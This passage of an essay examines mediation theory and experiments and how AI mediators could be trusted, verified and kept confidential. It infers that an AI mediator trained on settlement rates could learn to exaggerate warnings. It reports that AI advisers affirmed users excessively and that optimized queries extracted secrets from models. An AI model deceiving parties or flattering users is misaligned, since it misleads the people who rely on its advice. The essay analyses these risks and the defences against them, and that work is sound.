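The 38% row matches the behaviour in the lab when silent messages are counted as the computer read them. Fighting gains only one point, but that makes rejection the better choice. Once strong parties expect each other to reject, the argument from the previous equilibrium applies, and an opponent who accepts is probably weak. A small amount of lying therefore lowers the predicted rate of peace from 87.5% to about 56%. Casella and colleagues prove that the same sudden drop occurs wherever the best rule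 uses obfuscation, which is where a mediator is supposed to beat direct talks. They therefore urge caution about Meirowitz and colleagues' result that mediation needn't encourage states to arm, because it relies on the same rule.

Truthful strong parties accepted 64% of equal splits, although the equilibria with any lying predict that they accept none. They may have accepted because they disliked risk, but Casella and colleagues found little support for this in how the same people behaved elsewhere in the experiment. For example, the strong parties who accepted equal splits most often had, if anything, made less cautious demands when they were weak in the practice rounds.

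Casella and colleagues think it more likely that strong subjects accepted equal splits because the mistake cost them little. Given how others actually behaved, about 59% of the opponents who accepted an equal split were weak. A strong party would have gained about 4 points on average by rejecting an equal split, or 44 cents if the round counted for payment. Over the whole game at q = 1/2, 93% of subjects lost less than 5% of their best possible payoff when they were strong, and 64% lost less than 5% when they were weak. Random choices would have kept only 11% of them within that margin when weak, so the subjects weren't choosing at random. Many ways of playing thus cost a player almost nothing but produce very different amounts of conflict.

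The sessions with q = 1/3 show this most clearly, because the rule there uses no obfuscation and the fragile equilibrium isn't involved. About three in ten strong parties either lied or stayed silent, so the computer treated them as weak. Most of them then rejected the recommendation and fought. They lost no points by doing this, because a strong party gets 70 points against a weak opponent whether it reports truthfully and accepts the large share or lies and fights, and two strong parties fight under this rule anyway. But the weak opponent often loses the 30 points it would have received if the strong party had reported truthfully. Casella and colleagues suggest that some strong subjects may have preferred to start the fight themselves rather than leave the decision to the computer.

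### Would more careful parties do better?

The subjects were students who played for small sums against a new stranger each round. Firms and governments have more at stake, take advice, and often face the same opponent again, so a party caught bluffing may lose credibility in the next dispute. The observed rates of peace therefore can't be used to predict the outcomes of real disputes between firms or between states.

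More careful parties would not necessarily make the rule work. In the lab at q = 1/2, strong parties did better by rejecting equal splits, and those who accepted kept the peace for a slightly lower payoff. If all strong parties had rejected equal splits while the reports stayed the same, peace would have fallen from 55% to about 38%. Careful weak parties would have lied less, because honesty was their best choice given how others behaved. If every weak party is honest, the result depends on what strong parties expect of each other, and peace could be anywhere from 56% to 87.5%.

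A designer has more control over the rule itself. Casella and colleagues suggest giving it some slack, so that honesty and acceptance are strictly better than the alternatives. The previous section gave one such rule, and a rule with more slack can tolerate more lying. Suppose the computer recommends the unequal split 80% of the time when one party reports being strong and the other weak, and an equal split 35% of the time when both report being strong. If everyone is honest and accepts, the probability of peace is about 84%. Under this rule, strong parties would still do best to accept an equal split even if two in five weak parties lied, as long as other strong parties were honest and accepted too.

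This version would break down if lying and rejections were both as common as they were in the lab. It also leaves in place the equilibrium in which strong parties reject because they expect each other to. A better rule would therefore also need a way to convince strong parties that others will accept.

An experiment reported in *Mediated Talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2019) gives some indirect evidence on rules with slack. It used a simpler problem in which only one side has a secret and there is no fight. The 456 subjects, undergraduates at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, each played 60 rounds as either a sender or a receiver. The sender learns which of two equally likely situations, s or t, holds and sends a message. The receiver then chooses one of three actions, which determines what both earn.

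A sender in situation s wants the receiver to know it. A sender in situation t gets 10 points if the receiver is sure of it and responds accordingly, but 130 if the receiver stays unsure and takes the safe action. When the two talk directly, a sender in situation t has a reason to claim s, so the receiver can't learn anything from the message. When a computer mediates, it passes on every "t" message but changes half of the "s" messages to "t". If the receiver sees "t", there is still a one-in-three chance that the sender is in situation s, so the safe action remains the best choice. A sender in situation t can therefore report it truthfully without making the receiver sure of it.

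In the first ten rounds, senders in situation t admitted it 79% of the time with the computer and 39% of the time in direct talk. In the last ten rounds, the figures were 75% and 12%, so subjects who talked directly learned to hide the truth, while those who used the computer stayed fairly honest. Blume and colleagues had deliberately avoided the exactly optimal rule, which would have left the receiver indifferent between two actions. The results fit the idea that slack helps, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that slack explains their different results.

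Other experiments also suggest that a mediator who blurs messages gets people to reveal more of the truth. *Mediated Talk*, a short survey by Blume, Lai and Lim (2024), cites a whistleblowing study by Chassang and Zehnder in which a mediator improved the flow of information compared with direct questions. It lists the experiment by Casella and colleagues, then still a working paper, as the case in which more truth didn't lead to more peace.

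The gains in the Hong Kong experiment were also smaller than the rise in honesty would suggest. Mediation raised payoffs moderately, but receivers still earned less on average than the 95 points they could have expected by ignoring every message and always taking the safe action. After a "t" message from the computer, receivers in the last ten rounds chose, 23% of the time, an action that beats the safe one only if the chance of situation t is above about 77%. No belief about the sender's behaviour can justify that choice, because the computer changes so many "s" messages to "t" that the chance never exceeds two in three. Blume and colleagues note that this pattern would appear if about a fifth of the receivers treated the computer's message as if it had come straight from the sender, even though they had read the mediation rule, taken a quiz and played dozens of rounds.

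## Why the parties would believe an AI mediator

The computers in these experiments had no information of their own and no stake in the result. Mediators in real disputes often know things that a party doesn't, and they have their own reasons for wanting a settlement. A party warned by a mediator therefore has to ask whether the mediator would give the same warning if the danger were small.

In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, tried to mediate between Argentina and Britain. He sent an envoy to tell General Galtieri, Argentina's leader, that Britain would fight if the talks failed. This was true, but Galtieri answered, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), the political scientist Andrew Kydd built a model to explain why such warnings fail, and concluded that a mediator who wants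 only peace has trouble being believed.

### Kydd's model

One side, the holder, has more of a disputed prize than it could expect to get from a war, as Argentina did once it had taken the Falkland Islands. Whether the other side, the claimant, would fight for a larger share depends on how much a war would harm it, which only the claimant knows. The mediator has some evidence about this, perhaps from its own intelligence services, and advises the holder. The holder then proposes a division, and the claimant accepts it or fights.

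If they agree, the holder gets a share x and the claimant gets 1 − x. If they fight, the payoffs are the same as in Fearon's model: p − c<sub>1</sub> for the holder, whose chance of winning is p, and 1 − p − c<sub>2</sub> for the claimant. The mediator gets bx from an agreement and bp − c<sub>M</sub> from a war, where b is its bias and c<sub>M</sub> is its loss from a war. It favours the holder if b is positive and the claimant if b is negative. If b = 0, its payoff depends only on whether there is a war.

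In Kydd's numerical example, the holder has 0.6 of the prize and a 0.4 chance of winning a war. War costs the holder and the mediator 0.3 each, while the claimant's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4. The half of claimants whose cost is below 0.2 would rather fight than leave things as they are. The mediator's evidence about which half the claimant belongs to is right 60% of the time.

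Without a mediator, the holder proposes to keep 0.45, and the risk of war is 12.5%. The next table, calculated from Kydd's formulas, gives the results if the holder believes whatever the mediator says.

| The mediator's evidence | What it tells the holder | Share the holder proposes to keep | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claimant will probably back down | The truth | 0.50 | 20% |
| The claimant will probably back down | "They are ready to fight" | 0.417 | 3.3% |
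| The claimant is probably ready to fight | The truth | 0.417 | 5% |
| The claimant is probably ready to fight | "They will back down" | 0.50 | 30% |

Whatever evidence the mediator has, saying that the claimant is ready to fight makes war less likely, so a mediator with b = 0 will always say it. The holder can work this out, so it ignores the warning and proposes 0.45, as it would with no mediator.

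A mediator that favours the holder also loses something by exaggerating, because the holder then gives away more than it needs to. If the evidence suggests that the claimant will back down, the mediator prefers to tell the truth when

0.8 × 0.5b + 0.2 × (0.4b − 0.3) > 0.967 × 0.417b + 0.033 × (0.4b − 0.3)

which holds when b is above about 0.78. A second condition keeps b below about 1.38. Above that, the mediator cares so much about the holder's share that it would hide a real danger of war to prevent a concession. At b = 1, the mediator's interests in this example are the same as the holder's, so it has no reason to mislead it. A friend's warning is believable because the friend would gladly have reported that no concession was needed.

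Kydd contrasts Haig, who admitted his sympathy for Britain, with the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin. In June 1999, during NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo, Chernomyrdin met the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, in Belgrade. Russian officials told Milošević to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Russia was known to side with Serbia, so it had little reason to invent the threat. Kydd acknowledges a dissenting account, in which Russia's interests had already diverged from Milošević's and the threat of invasion mattered little.

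Kydd (2002), in a draft of *Which Side Are You On?*, also explained that NATO would accept a mediator that favoured Serbia because only such a mediator could convince Serbia that NATO was serious. A side that isn't willing to fight would prefer to keep an informed mediator out, but it may have to accept one too if refusing looks like weakness.

But a mediator can be believed without reducing the risk of war. In the example, the two kinds of evidence are equally common, so the average risk with an honest and trusted mediator is 12.5%, the same as with no mediator. Its advice prevents some wars by making the holder more generous and causes as many by making the holder bolder. If the evidence were right 90% of the time, honest advice would cut the risk to 5%. The mediator would also need much less bias to be believed, with b only having to exceed about 0.17. Kydd presents the model as showing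 that mediation makes conflict less likely, but by his formulas this depends on how accurate the mediator's information is.

### Other reasons to believe a mediator

Kydd's mediator cares only about whether there is a war and about the terms of the settlement. Suppose it also has a reason not to lie, because it values honesty or might be caught. In the example, a neutral mediator that exaggerates lowers the risk of war by at most 16.7 percentage points (from 20% to 3.3%), so it will tell the truth if it considers lying more than a sixth as bad as a war. If its only reason not to lie is that it might be caught, and only one lie in ten is discovered, it would have to consider being caught about 1.7 times as bad as a war.

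Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues extend Kydd's theory by arguing that democratic states make more credible mediators, because their media are more likely to expose a deception and the government would then suffer politically. But this particular lie is hard to expose, because if the holder makes a concession and the claimant accepts, nobody finds out whether the claimant would have fought.

A mediator that is indifferent between war and peace has no reason to lie. Fey and Ramsay note that if such a mediator is also unbiased and knows the other side's secret, its advice is credible. But even a slight preference for peace gives an otherwise neutral mediator a reason to exaggerate. Kydd rules out indifferent mediators by assuming that mediators want an agreement, which is reasonable for people and governments.

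Rauchhaus, in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (2006), concluded from a similar model that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones. Much of the disagreement with Kydd comes from the meaning of "impartial". Kydd's neutral mediator is indifferent between all settlements, while Rauchhaus's impartial mediator prefers terms between the two settlements the parties might reach, so it has a reason to object to an unnecessarily large concession. An instruction to "be neutral" could mean either, but only the second gives the mediator any interest in whether a concession is needed.

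The statistical evidence is also divided. Kydd cites Christopher Gelpi's study of crises between 1918 and 1988, in which states that challenged the status quo did worse if the mediator was their ally. This fits the idea that a friend can persuade a state to give way, though Kydd concedes that many of these mediators were great powers, which could also offer rewards or make threats. Rauchhaus found that mediation aimed at the parties' lack of information was highly effective and that impartial mediators did better. Fey and Ramsay reached a contrary result from the same dataset for mediators who only passed on information. How researchers classify mediation may explain part of the gap. Rauchhaus counted conciliation as a light form of mediation, although a conciliator also examines the dispute and tries to define the terms of a settlement.

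*Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (Menninga, 2024) reviews studies that reach different conclusions about mediator bias. Savun argues that a mediator's closeness to one side matters less than how much closer it is to that side than to the other. Svensson found that mediators who favoured the government made an agreement in a civil war more likely, while those who favoured the rebels had no effect. Menninga's own study covers mediation in civil wars from 1989 to 2005, almost half of which involved more than one mediator. Teams with a mediator close to each side were more likely to obtain an agreement, but only if the team was small.

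### When the mediator is bound to a rule

The case for neutrality is stronger if the mediator has no information of its own and can commit to a rule. Hörner and colleagues model such a mediator, which only turns the parties' confidential reports into recommendations. The parties don't have to trust its judgment about the opponent, because they know how it will use the reports. Hörner and colleagues accept that some bias may help a mediator who has independent information to pass on. They defend the assumption of neutrality by noting that single states, which usually have interests of their own, make up less than a third of the mediators in mediated crises.

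*Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution* (Salamanca, 2023) shows how much the result changes when a mediator commits to a plan that both parties know. In its model, one party knows a secret and the other has to make a decision that affects both. The mediator hears the secret in a caucus and then recommends a decision, following a plan that deliberately blurs the information. A biased mediator chooses the plan that is best on average for the side it favours. In most of the cases the model covers, the outcome is the same whichever side that is.

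The exception is disputes in which the secret matters much more to the decision-maker than to the party that holds it. If learning the secret would shift the decision-maker's preferred choice at least twice as far as it shifts the informed party's, disclosure hurts the informed party on average. A mediator on the informed party's side then protects it by passing on nothing, but a mediator on the decision-maker's side may still help.

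Salamanca also objects that Kydd takes the mediator's information as given, although Haig presumably learned about Britain's resolve from the British government. If so, Galtieri had a second reason for doubt, since Britain would have wanted Haig to believe it would fight whether or not that was true. Kydd also recognizes that parties may bluff to mediators, but he assumes that a mediator can draw on other sources as well.

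Moderate bias can be harmless even in a setting closer to that of Hörner and colleagues. In *Biased Mediation*, Kim and Lee (2024) find that parties who know little about each other accept a biased mediator if the bias isn't too strong, and that this mediator can be as good at securing peace as a neutral one. The biased mediator gives its preferred side a larger share and compensates the other side with a better chance of a peaceful settlement.

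Kydd thought that models in which the mediator follows a fixed rule were unsuitable for international politics. He wrote that the mediator in them is "really an automaton, not an actor with preferences and beliefs", and that a real mediator who wants peace would not let a war start when it had the information to prevent it. A simple program is an automaton, so his objection has much less force against one that follows a fixed rule, provided that the people who run it can't override it when the rule requires it to quit.

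### What an AI mediator has been rewarded for

A language-model mediator is harder to classify. Developers train such models partly by rewarding some outputs over others. If the reward depends on whether the parties settle, training will strengthen messages that lead to settlements, which may include exaggerated warnings about the other side's resolve. The model would then resemble Kydd's neutral mediator, even if nobody intended it to mislead. This is an inference from Kydd's model, since none of the experiments with AI mediators described so far tested for such exaggeration. But parties who knew how the developer had trained the mediator would discount its warnings even if they never caught it exaggerating.

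An AI mediator's instructions can also favour settlement. Hale and Gratch told theirs to be neutral, to guide the parties to a "voluntary agreement", and to intervene for reasons that included deadlock and unreasonable demands. The human mediators in the experiment earned a bonus of $1.50 to $3.00 if the parties agreed and nothing extra if either walked away, so both kinds of mediator were working towards a deal. The experiment can't show whether either would mislead a party to get one, because it didn't give the mediators evidence about how much the other side was prepared to concede.

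A developer could try to avoid the problem by rewarding accuracy as well as settlement. In the model, this would penalize lying, and a neutral mediator becomes believable once the penalty is large enough. Alternatively, the developer could leave settlement out of the reward. Either approach works only if the parties can tell that the developer has used it.

Another option is to give each side its own AI adviser, which would be openly partial, as Kydd recommends. A company's lawyer already has this role in a lawsuit, and the company may be more likely to believe her warning that the case is weak than the same warning from a mediator who is paid to settle. But an adviser can also be too partial, as the upper limit on b shows. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* reports that 36.6% of the messages from an AI system that prepared people for a dispute with roommates contained affirming content,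 compared with 18.9% of those from professional mediators. Afterward, people who had talked to the AI system attached slightly more importance to the disputed issues, while those who had talked to a human attached less. An AI adviser that mostly agrees with its user may fail to tell the user when to give way.

In the same study, participants rated their trust in the mediator on a five-point scale before and after a conversation of eight to ten minutes. The average rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the AI system (20 people) and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the professional mediators (18 people). The gains are almost equal, but the groups were small and the participants were students preparing for an imaginary quarrel. The mediators also had no information about the roommates' actual wishes, so the ratings can't show whether participants would have believed a warning about the other side.

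### Who stands behind the mediator

The parties also have to consider who profits from the mediator's work and who can change it. The comparison below is mostly inferred from the models and cases above.

| | Human professional | Mediating state | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from a settlement | A good record, and sometimes a fee that depends on the result | Peace, and often terms that suit its own interests | No income of its own, but its training may favour settlement and its developer may gain customers |
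| Reputation at risk | Personal standing, on which future work depends | Credibility with other governments and with its own public | The developer's business, and trust in every copy of the model |
| Source of payment | Usually the parties | Its own budget | One party, both parties, the developer or a government |
| Power to replace or retrain | The parties can choose someone else, but nobody can rewrite the mediator's judgment | A new government can change the policy | The developer can change the model, and its home state may be able to force a change |
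| Commitment to walking out | Weak if staying brings more fees or a better record | Weak if the state badly wants peace | Strong for a fixed program that nobody can override, and uncertain for a language model |

A fee can turn a neutral intermediary into a biased one. Yamaguchi's *Bilateral Bargaining with a Biased Intermediary* (2025) models a go-between who proposes a price to a seller and a buyer and earns a percentage of it, as an estate agent does. She prefers a high price and can't commit to one in advance. Even so, hiring her can lead to more worthwhile sales than letting the seller name the price. She doesn't know the lowest price the seller would accept, so she is sometimes willing to try a low price that a seller with a high valuation would never offer. This advantage disappears if the commission is too large, because she then always proposes the high price when a sale is possible.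 In the model, an unbiased intermediary always does better than a biased one.

An AI provider that charged a percentage of the settlement would have a similar incentive to favour the party that receives the money. A fee for each settlement would remove that bias but reward the provider for getting the parties to settle, which is the problem in Kydd's model. A fixed fee, paid equally by both sides whether or not they agree, would avoid both incentives. The provider might still want a high settlement rate to show to future customers.

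Reputation could be a stronger reason to trust a widely used AI system than an individual mediator. If copies of one model handle thousands of disputes, a pattern of exaggeration is easier to find than a single lie, and discovering it would damage all of the developer's mediation business. But confidentiality makes such patterns harder to see, because each party knows only what the mediator told it. Reputation also protects the parties less when a dispute is so important that someone would risk a scandal to influence it. A developer might not sacrifice its business to help one company in a contract dispute, but a government might be willing to sacrifice a developer's reputation to gain an advantage in a war.

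A developer can retrain an AI mediator between two sessions, and the parties may not notice. Someone can bribe or threaten a human mediator, but can't alter her judgment without her knowledge. Two firms can address this risk in their contract with the provider and sue if it breaks the terms. A government whose opponent is allied with the developer's home state has no comparable protection, and may reasonably treat the system as that state's mediator even if the model is even-handed.

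Kydd's argument suggests that a government might believe a warning from a system controlled by its ally more readily than one from a neutral system. But Russia's sympathy with Serbia was public policy, and Milošević could judge it from years of experience. The country where a company trained a model is much weaker evidence of what the model's advice will favour.

### Making the rule checkable

Commitment can replace bias as a reason to believe a mediator only if the parties can check what the mediator is committed to. The developer of a fixed-rule mediator can publish the whole program. The main example from Hörner and colleagues' model has only three combinations of reports, each with stated probabilities. An engineer on each side could read the code and confirm that it follows the rule.

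The random part of the rule needs more care, because the parties can't tell from one dispute whether the mediator drew lots fairly. They could supply the randomness themselves with the same two-number lottery as in direct talks, each giving its number to the program privately. Neither should see the lottery's result before deciding whether to accept the recommendation, because the two together could reveal what the opponent reported.

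Publishing a language model's prompt, the written instructions it receives, achieves much less. What the model writes also depends on its weights (the billions of numbers that the developer sets by training it), on everything the parties have written, and usually on random choices among possible words. Two models can follow the same prompt differently, and nobody can list all the conversations that might occur.

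Hale and Gratch's mediator shows that parties may be unable to predict an AI mediator's behaviour even from precise instructions. After each message, one model rated the need to intervene from one to ten, and a score above seven triggered a second model to write something. The threshold is exact, but the parties couldn't predict from it which remarks would score above seven. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, a separate module was supposed to reject replies that only validated the user, yet the system still affirmed people about twice as often as the human mediators did. After the researchers revised the instructions, the rate fell to 16.8%. The revision clearly helped, but the researchers had to measure the model's behaviour to learn the effect of either version.

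Keeping the weights fixed would deal with quiet retraining. Hale and Gratch used versions of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025, which identifies the models they meant to test. In a serious dispute, however, parties relying on a version label on a company's server would have to trust the company. They could instead keep a copy of the weights on a machine that both sides have inspected, and compare its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, with the one they recorded when they chose the model. They would have to protect the prompt and the other software around the model in the same way, since changing either can change the advice. These checks would ensure that the parties use the model they tested, but would not show whether it is fair.

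Joint procurement, in which the parties choose and pay for the system together, gives each of them a veto over later changes. It works best before a dispute begins. *Toward an Understanding of Optimal Mediation Choice* (Kim and Lim, 2026), a laboratory study, starts from a theoretical prediction that a party that already has private information won't necessarily choose the mediator that makes peace most likely. Salamanca adds that accepting or refusing a particular mediator can itself reveal information. Two firms could avoid both problems by naming the system in their original contract, when neither knows which of them will have the stronger case. Governments could do the same in a treaty, though a government that later disliked the choice could refuse to take part.

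Outside testers can then examine how the chosen version behaves by running it through the same invented dispute hundreds of times with one detail changed, which they couldn't do with a human mediator. To test for Kydd's problem, they would give the model evidence that one side will back down and check whether it tells the other side. In Kydd's example, an honest mediator would report a readiness to fight in about half of all disputes, so the chance of it doing so ten times in a row would be about one in a thousand.

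Testers could look for national bias by swapping the countries' names while keeping the facts the same, or by translating the whole dispute into the other side's language. Neither Hale and Gratch nor *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* ran such a test, which would matter far more for a border dispute than for a disagreement about a refund or chores. Swapping names works less well for famous disputes, because the model may recognise the case from other details and draw on what it learned in training. Governments would therefore also need to test the model on the history and documents of their own dispute, with testers from both sides judging the answers.

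## What an AI mediator can know, check and keep secret

Once two parties have verified which program will mediate between them, each still has to decide what to tell it. A mediator handles three kinds of information: what the parties confide to it, what it finds out for itself, and what its proposals reveal to the other side. In Hörner and colleagues' model, parties stop telling the truth if they expect their reports to leak, so a mediator that reveals too much will learn less from them.

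An AI mediator would be less effective if it had little information about what each side valued. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), language-model agents traded in 30 simulated markets, either directly or through a mediating model whose proposals each agent could privately reject. When information about what each side valued was scarce or coarse, direct talks created more value because the agents could learn from each other's offers. The mediator did best with complete information, which brought it close to the largest possible gain. The two arrangements also differed in their prompts and goals, so access to information may not explain the whole difference in results.

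### Where human and AI mediators get their information

A human mediator usually meets one party at a time. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* points out that an AI system can talk privately with all of them at once. It can also easily go back to a party, which matters because priorities shift. Hale and Gratch asked participants before and after their dispute what they cared about, and the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.58, where 1 would mean no change. A mediator that relies on what a party said at the start may propose trades the party no longer wants.

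The clearest advantage of an AI system is how much it can read. Commercial disputes often depend on a line or a number in an obscure document, and Kim notes in *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI* that a legal team can have a model cross-reference years of transactions within seconds. An AI mediator could do this with both sides' files. A human mediator relies mostly on what each side's lawyers point out, unless she uses similar software.

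An experienced mediator remembers how similar disputes ended, but she can't forget one company's secrets when its competitor hires her. A language model keeps nothing from a conversation after it ends unless somebody stores the conversation. A provider that stored thousands of settlements could learn what firms in a given position tend to accept, but each client's information might then help its future opponents.

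A mediating state can draw on its diplomats and intelligence services for facts from outside the talks. An AI system can search public records or satellite images if its operator allows it to. But each search could reveal what the dispute is about, so the most secure designs give the model only what the parties submit.

Human experts are hardest to replace when a settlement depends on politics and personalities. A language model's training text contains a great deal about heads of government but very little about which member of a company's board is blocking a deal. A human mediator can learn that in private conversations with people who would never put it in writing.

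### Three ways to protect what the parties submit

Secure multi-party computation is a cryptographic method for calculating a result from several parties' data without any party revealing its data. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two companies that want to know how many age groups they both sell to. Each writes its age groups as a row of ones and zeros. The first company breaks the calculation into a series of simple logical steps and encrypts them along with its row. The second gets the keys for its own row through a procedure that hides from the first company which keys it took. It then runs the encrypted steps and decrypts the result with a last key from the first company.

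This method's security rests on mathematics. The method works well for a task as simple as comparing two prices, but it is far too slow for a language model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites systems that need five to eight minutes for each token (a word or part of a word), even with a fairly small model. A reply of 300 tokens would take at least a day.

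Trusted hardware is much faster. A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that other software on the same machine can't read or alter, and running a model inside one typically slows it down by less than 7%. The chip can also use remote attestation to prove which program it is running. A party sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of the program and signs both the fingerprint and the number with a secret key stored in the hardware. The party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it agreed to. The random number stops anyone from passing off an old proof as a new one. But the parties have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and an attacker may still infer secrets from side channels such as the chip's power consumption.

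Shumailov and colleagues, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, propose using a language model as the trusted third party for questions too loosely defined for cryptography. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, and the inputs and outputs they will allow. To find out which of two people is richer, for example, the model could read both fortunes but return only "first" or "second". The model must retain nothing afterwards, and the parties must be able to verify that information leaves only by the agreed route. The model must also be trustworthy and good enough at the task. Shumailov and colleagues considered these requirements only partly achievable when they wrote, and they concede that the guarantees are weaker than cryptography's, because nobody can fully prove that a model will correctly follow an instruction in ordinary language.

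Shumailov and colleagues asked one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to check whether someone had coloured a network with three colours so that no two connected points matched. The task has a definite answer, but the model was right only 35% of the time, though newer models are much more capable. They also noticed that the model was better at writing code for the check than at doing the check. A mediator can likewise leave the comparison of two prices to ordinary code and use the language model for reading and writing text.

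Duddu and He built a working version of this idea, using models with seven to nine billion parameters. The sealed hardware protected the data from outsiders, but the models' answers still revealed secrets. Questions they optimized to extract sensitive details succeeded between 49% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the task. Duddu and He then retrained the models and added a second model to check each answer and rewrite any that leaked, which cut the success rate to 5% or less.

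The true leak rate may be higher, because copies of the same model, Qwen3-8B, screened the answers and later checked them for paraphrased secrets, and could miss the same leaks both times. The system also needed a list of the sensitive items beforehand. Names and places are easy to list, but almost anything a mediator writes can reveal a negotiating position.

### Erasing what the program has read

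A program can delete everything it has learned, which no human mediator can do. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies this to an inventor who can't get funding without explaining an invention, but fears that the investor will then use it without paying. Each side sends an AI agent into sealed hardware. The inventor's agent reveals the invention, the investor's agent assesses it, and the agents bargain. If they agree, the hardware releases the invention and the payment together. Otherwise, it deletes the whole session.

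Suppose the invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it. In the model, an inventor without this protection reveals nothing and keeps 40. With the protection, the agents split the extra 60 equally, so the inventor gets 70 and the investor 30.

The basic result assumes secure hardware and agents that serve their owners perfectly, but Stephenson and colleagues also consider cases where either assumption fails. The arrangement can still work when agents misjudge prices considerably, provided the investor caps the budget and the inventor's agent rejects low offers. In one example, the investor still gains on average with random errors of up to almost 60% of the most valuable invention's worth, compared with 40% without a cap.

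Stephenson and colleagues estimate how valuable a secret can be before the companies that run the hardware would profit from stealing it. Five companies each hold part of the key, and any three can unlock the secret. If three colluding companies have a 4.4% chance of getting caught, and each would then lose business worth $7.5 billion, theft is unprofitable for secrets worth less than about $1 billion. The researchers call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", but if the estimate is roughly right, the secrets in all but the largest commercial disputes fall below that threshold. The estimate doesn't apply to states, because a government that wants a rival's military plans won't weigh them against lost cloud revenue. The government may also be able to force companies on its territory to cooperate.

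AI agents may not make use of such protection even when it exists. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models answer an investor's questions about an invention, and scored how much they revealed on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.303 when the prompt described the environment as unprotected and 0.445 when it described the environment as secure. A tool that appeared to confirm the security raised the average only to 0.468, while one that reported a failed check cut it to 0.091. After the apparent confirmation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed much more and GPT-4o much less. The experiment used no real secure hardware, so it measures only how the models respond to evidence of security. In their earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, AI players formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate under such protection.

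### What a "yes" or "no" gives away

All of these methods protect the program's inputs, but its output can still reveal a secret. Suppose one firm may settle a dispute by selling a patent to another. The seller's reserve price, the least it would accept, is $74 million. The buyer's, the most it would pay, is $90 million. Both enter their figures into a sealed program that reports only whether a deal is possible. It answers "yes", and the firms start bargaining over a price without knowing each other's figures.

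If the buyer's limit were $70 million, the answer would be "no". A buyer who had thought the seller's minimum was between $60 million and $100 million would then know it was above $70 million, and the seller would know the buyer's limit was below $74 million. A "no" can reveal much more. If the same buyer enters $98 million and still gets a "no", it knows the seller's minimum is between $98 million and $100 million.

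A buyer who can ask repeatedly doesn't need such luck. Suppose its true limit is $90 million, but it enters false figures while the seller's figure stays at $74 million:

| Figure the buyer enters ($ million) | Answer | Possible range of the seller's minimum ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Yes | 60–80 |
| 70 | No | 70–80 |
| 75 | Yes | 70–75 |
| 72.5 | No | 72.5–75 |
| 73.75 | No | 73.75–75 |

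Each answer halves the range. After five questions the buyer knows that $75 million is above the seller's minimum. It can offer that amount and keep $15 million of the $16 million that the two firms gain from the deal.

The buyer has a strong incentive to probe for the seller's minimum. Suppose that minimum is equally likely to be anywhere between $60 million and $100 million, and the buyer can make one final offer. Without the program, the buyer's best offer is $75 million, for an average gain of about $5.6 million. Using the program once and entering its true maximum doesn't change that average, but knowing the seller's exact minimum would double it to $11.25 million. A seller who expects probing will enter more than its true minimum, and the program will then sometimes answer "no" when a deal is possible.

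The simplest defence is to run the program once, on figures both sides have fixed beforehand. Duddu and He's hardware supports this by signing a fingerprint of each input, so a party can't later claim to have entered something else. Any further run would need both parties' consent and new figures from both. But a program that erases everything can't count its runs, so a record of them has to be kept elsewhere.

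A mediator that writes proposals in ordinary language gives away information in the same way, because each party can consider why the mediator proposed those terms. *CalBench* (2026), a test in which AI agents schedule meetings, measures such leaks. An agent that says an appointment would be hard to move reveals something about its calendar, even if it never says what the appointment is. Under Hörner and colleagues' rule, the mediator limits such inferences by sometimes recommending the same terms for different reports. A language model won't do this reliably unless its designer builds it in.

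Sometimes the answer to a question is itself the information that must stay secret. Stephenson and colleagues note that if the United States had merely confirmed during the Second World War that it had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction, rival programmes could have avoided approaches that would not work.

### Why a secret report can still be false

Confidentiality makes it safer to tell the truth, but it doesn't stop anyone from lying. In the patent example, the signed fingerprint proves which figure the seller entered, and it would do so just as well if the seller had lied and entered $95 million.

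A mediator can check some claims against evidence. Contracts, invoices and bank records can show what a firm promised and paid, a temperature sensor can show whether a shipment stayed cold, and satellite images can show where an army has put its tanks. Such evidence is stronger if it comes from the bank, sensor or satellite operator with an electronic signature, because a party could alter a file before uploading it.

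Sealed hardware lets a party prove a claim without handing over the evidence. Shumailov and colleagues describe a regulator that wants to know whether a company stores its customers' data safely. A model reads the company's code and database and returns only "yes" or "no". In a dispute over faulty parts, a supplier could let a program read its internal test results and confirm only that the parts passed.

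A true answer to a narrow question can still mislead. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and receives proof that the item on sale can lift 10,000 pounds and uses little petrol, when the item is actually an elephant. Parties in a dispute also choose which documents to submit, so a mediator has to ask what other documents should exist, such as test results for the batches the supplier left out.

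Intentions and resolve are much harder to check. Satellite images can show tanks near a border, but not whether the government will use them. Even if the minutes of a cabinet meeting are genuine, the ministers may change their minds. Evidence about strength usually needs interpretation too. In 1904, a sealed program could in principle have read Japan's plan of attack and reported to Russia only that Japan's chances were better than Russia believed. But the Russians would still have needed reasons to believe the plan was genuine and to trust the program's forecast of the war.

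Checking therefore helps most with secrets about a party's strength and least with secrets about how much loss it will tolerate. Fey and Ramsay found that a mediator relying on the parties' own reports adds nothing when the secret is of the second kind.

### How well language models keep secrets

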